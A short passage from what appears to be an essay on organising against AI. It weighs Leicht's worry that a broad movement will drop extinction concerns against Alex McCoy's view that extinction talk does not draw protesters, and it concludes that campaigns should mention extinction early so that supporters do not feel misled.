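Leicht worries that a movement that takes up every complaint about AI will drop extinction when it is time to write laws. Alex McCoy, a political organiser, answers that Congress will listen to whoever turns up, and that talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. Both could be right about their part of the problem. A campaign can start with complaints about a data centre or a chatbot, but it should say early on that it is also worried about extinction, because supporters who find out later may feel tricked.
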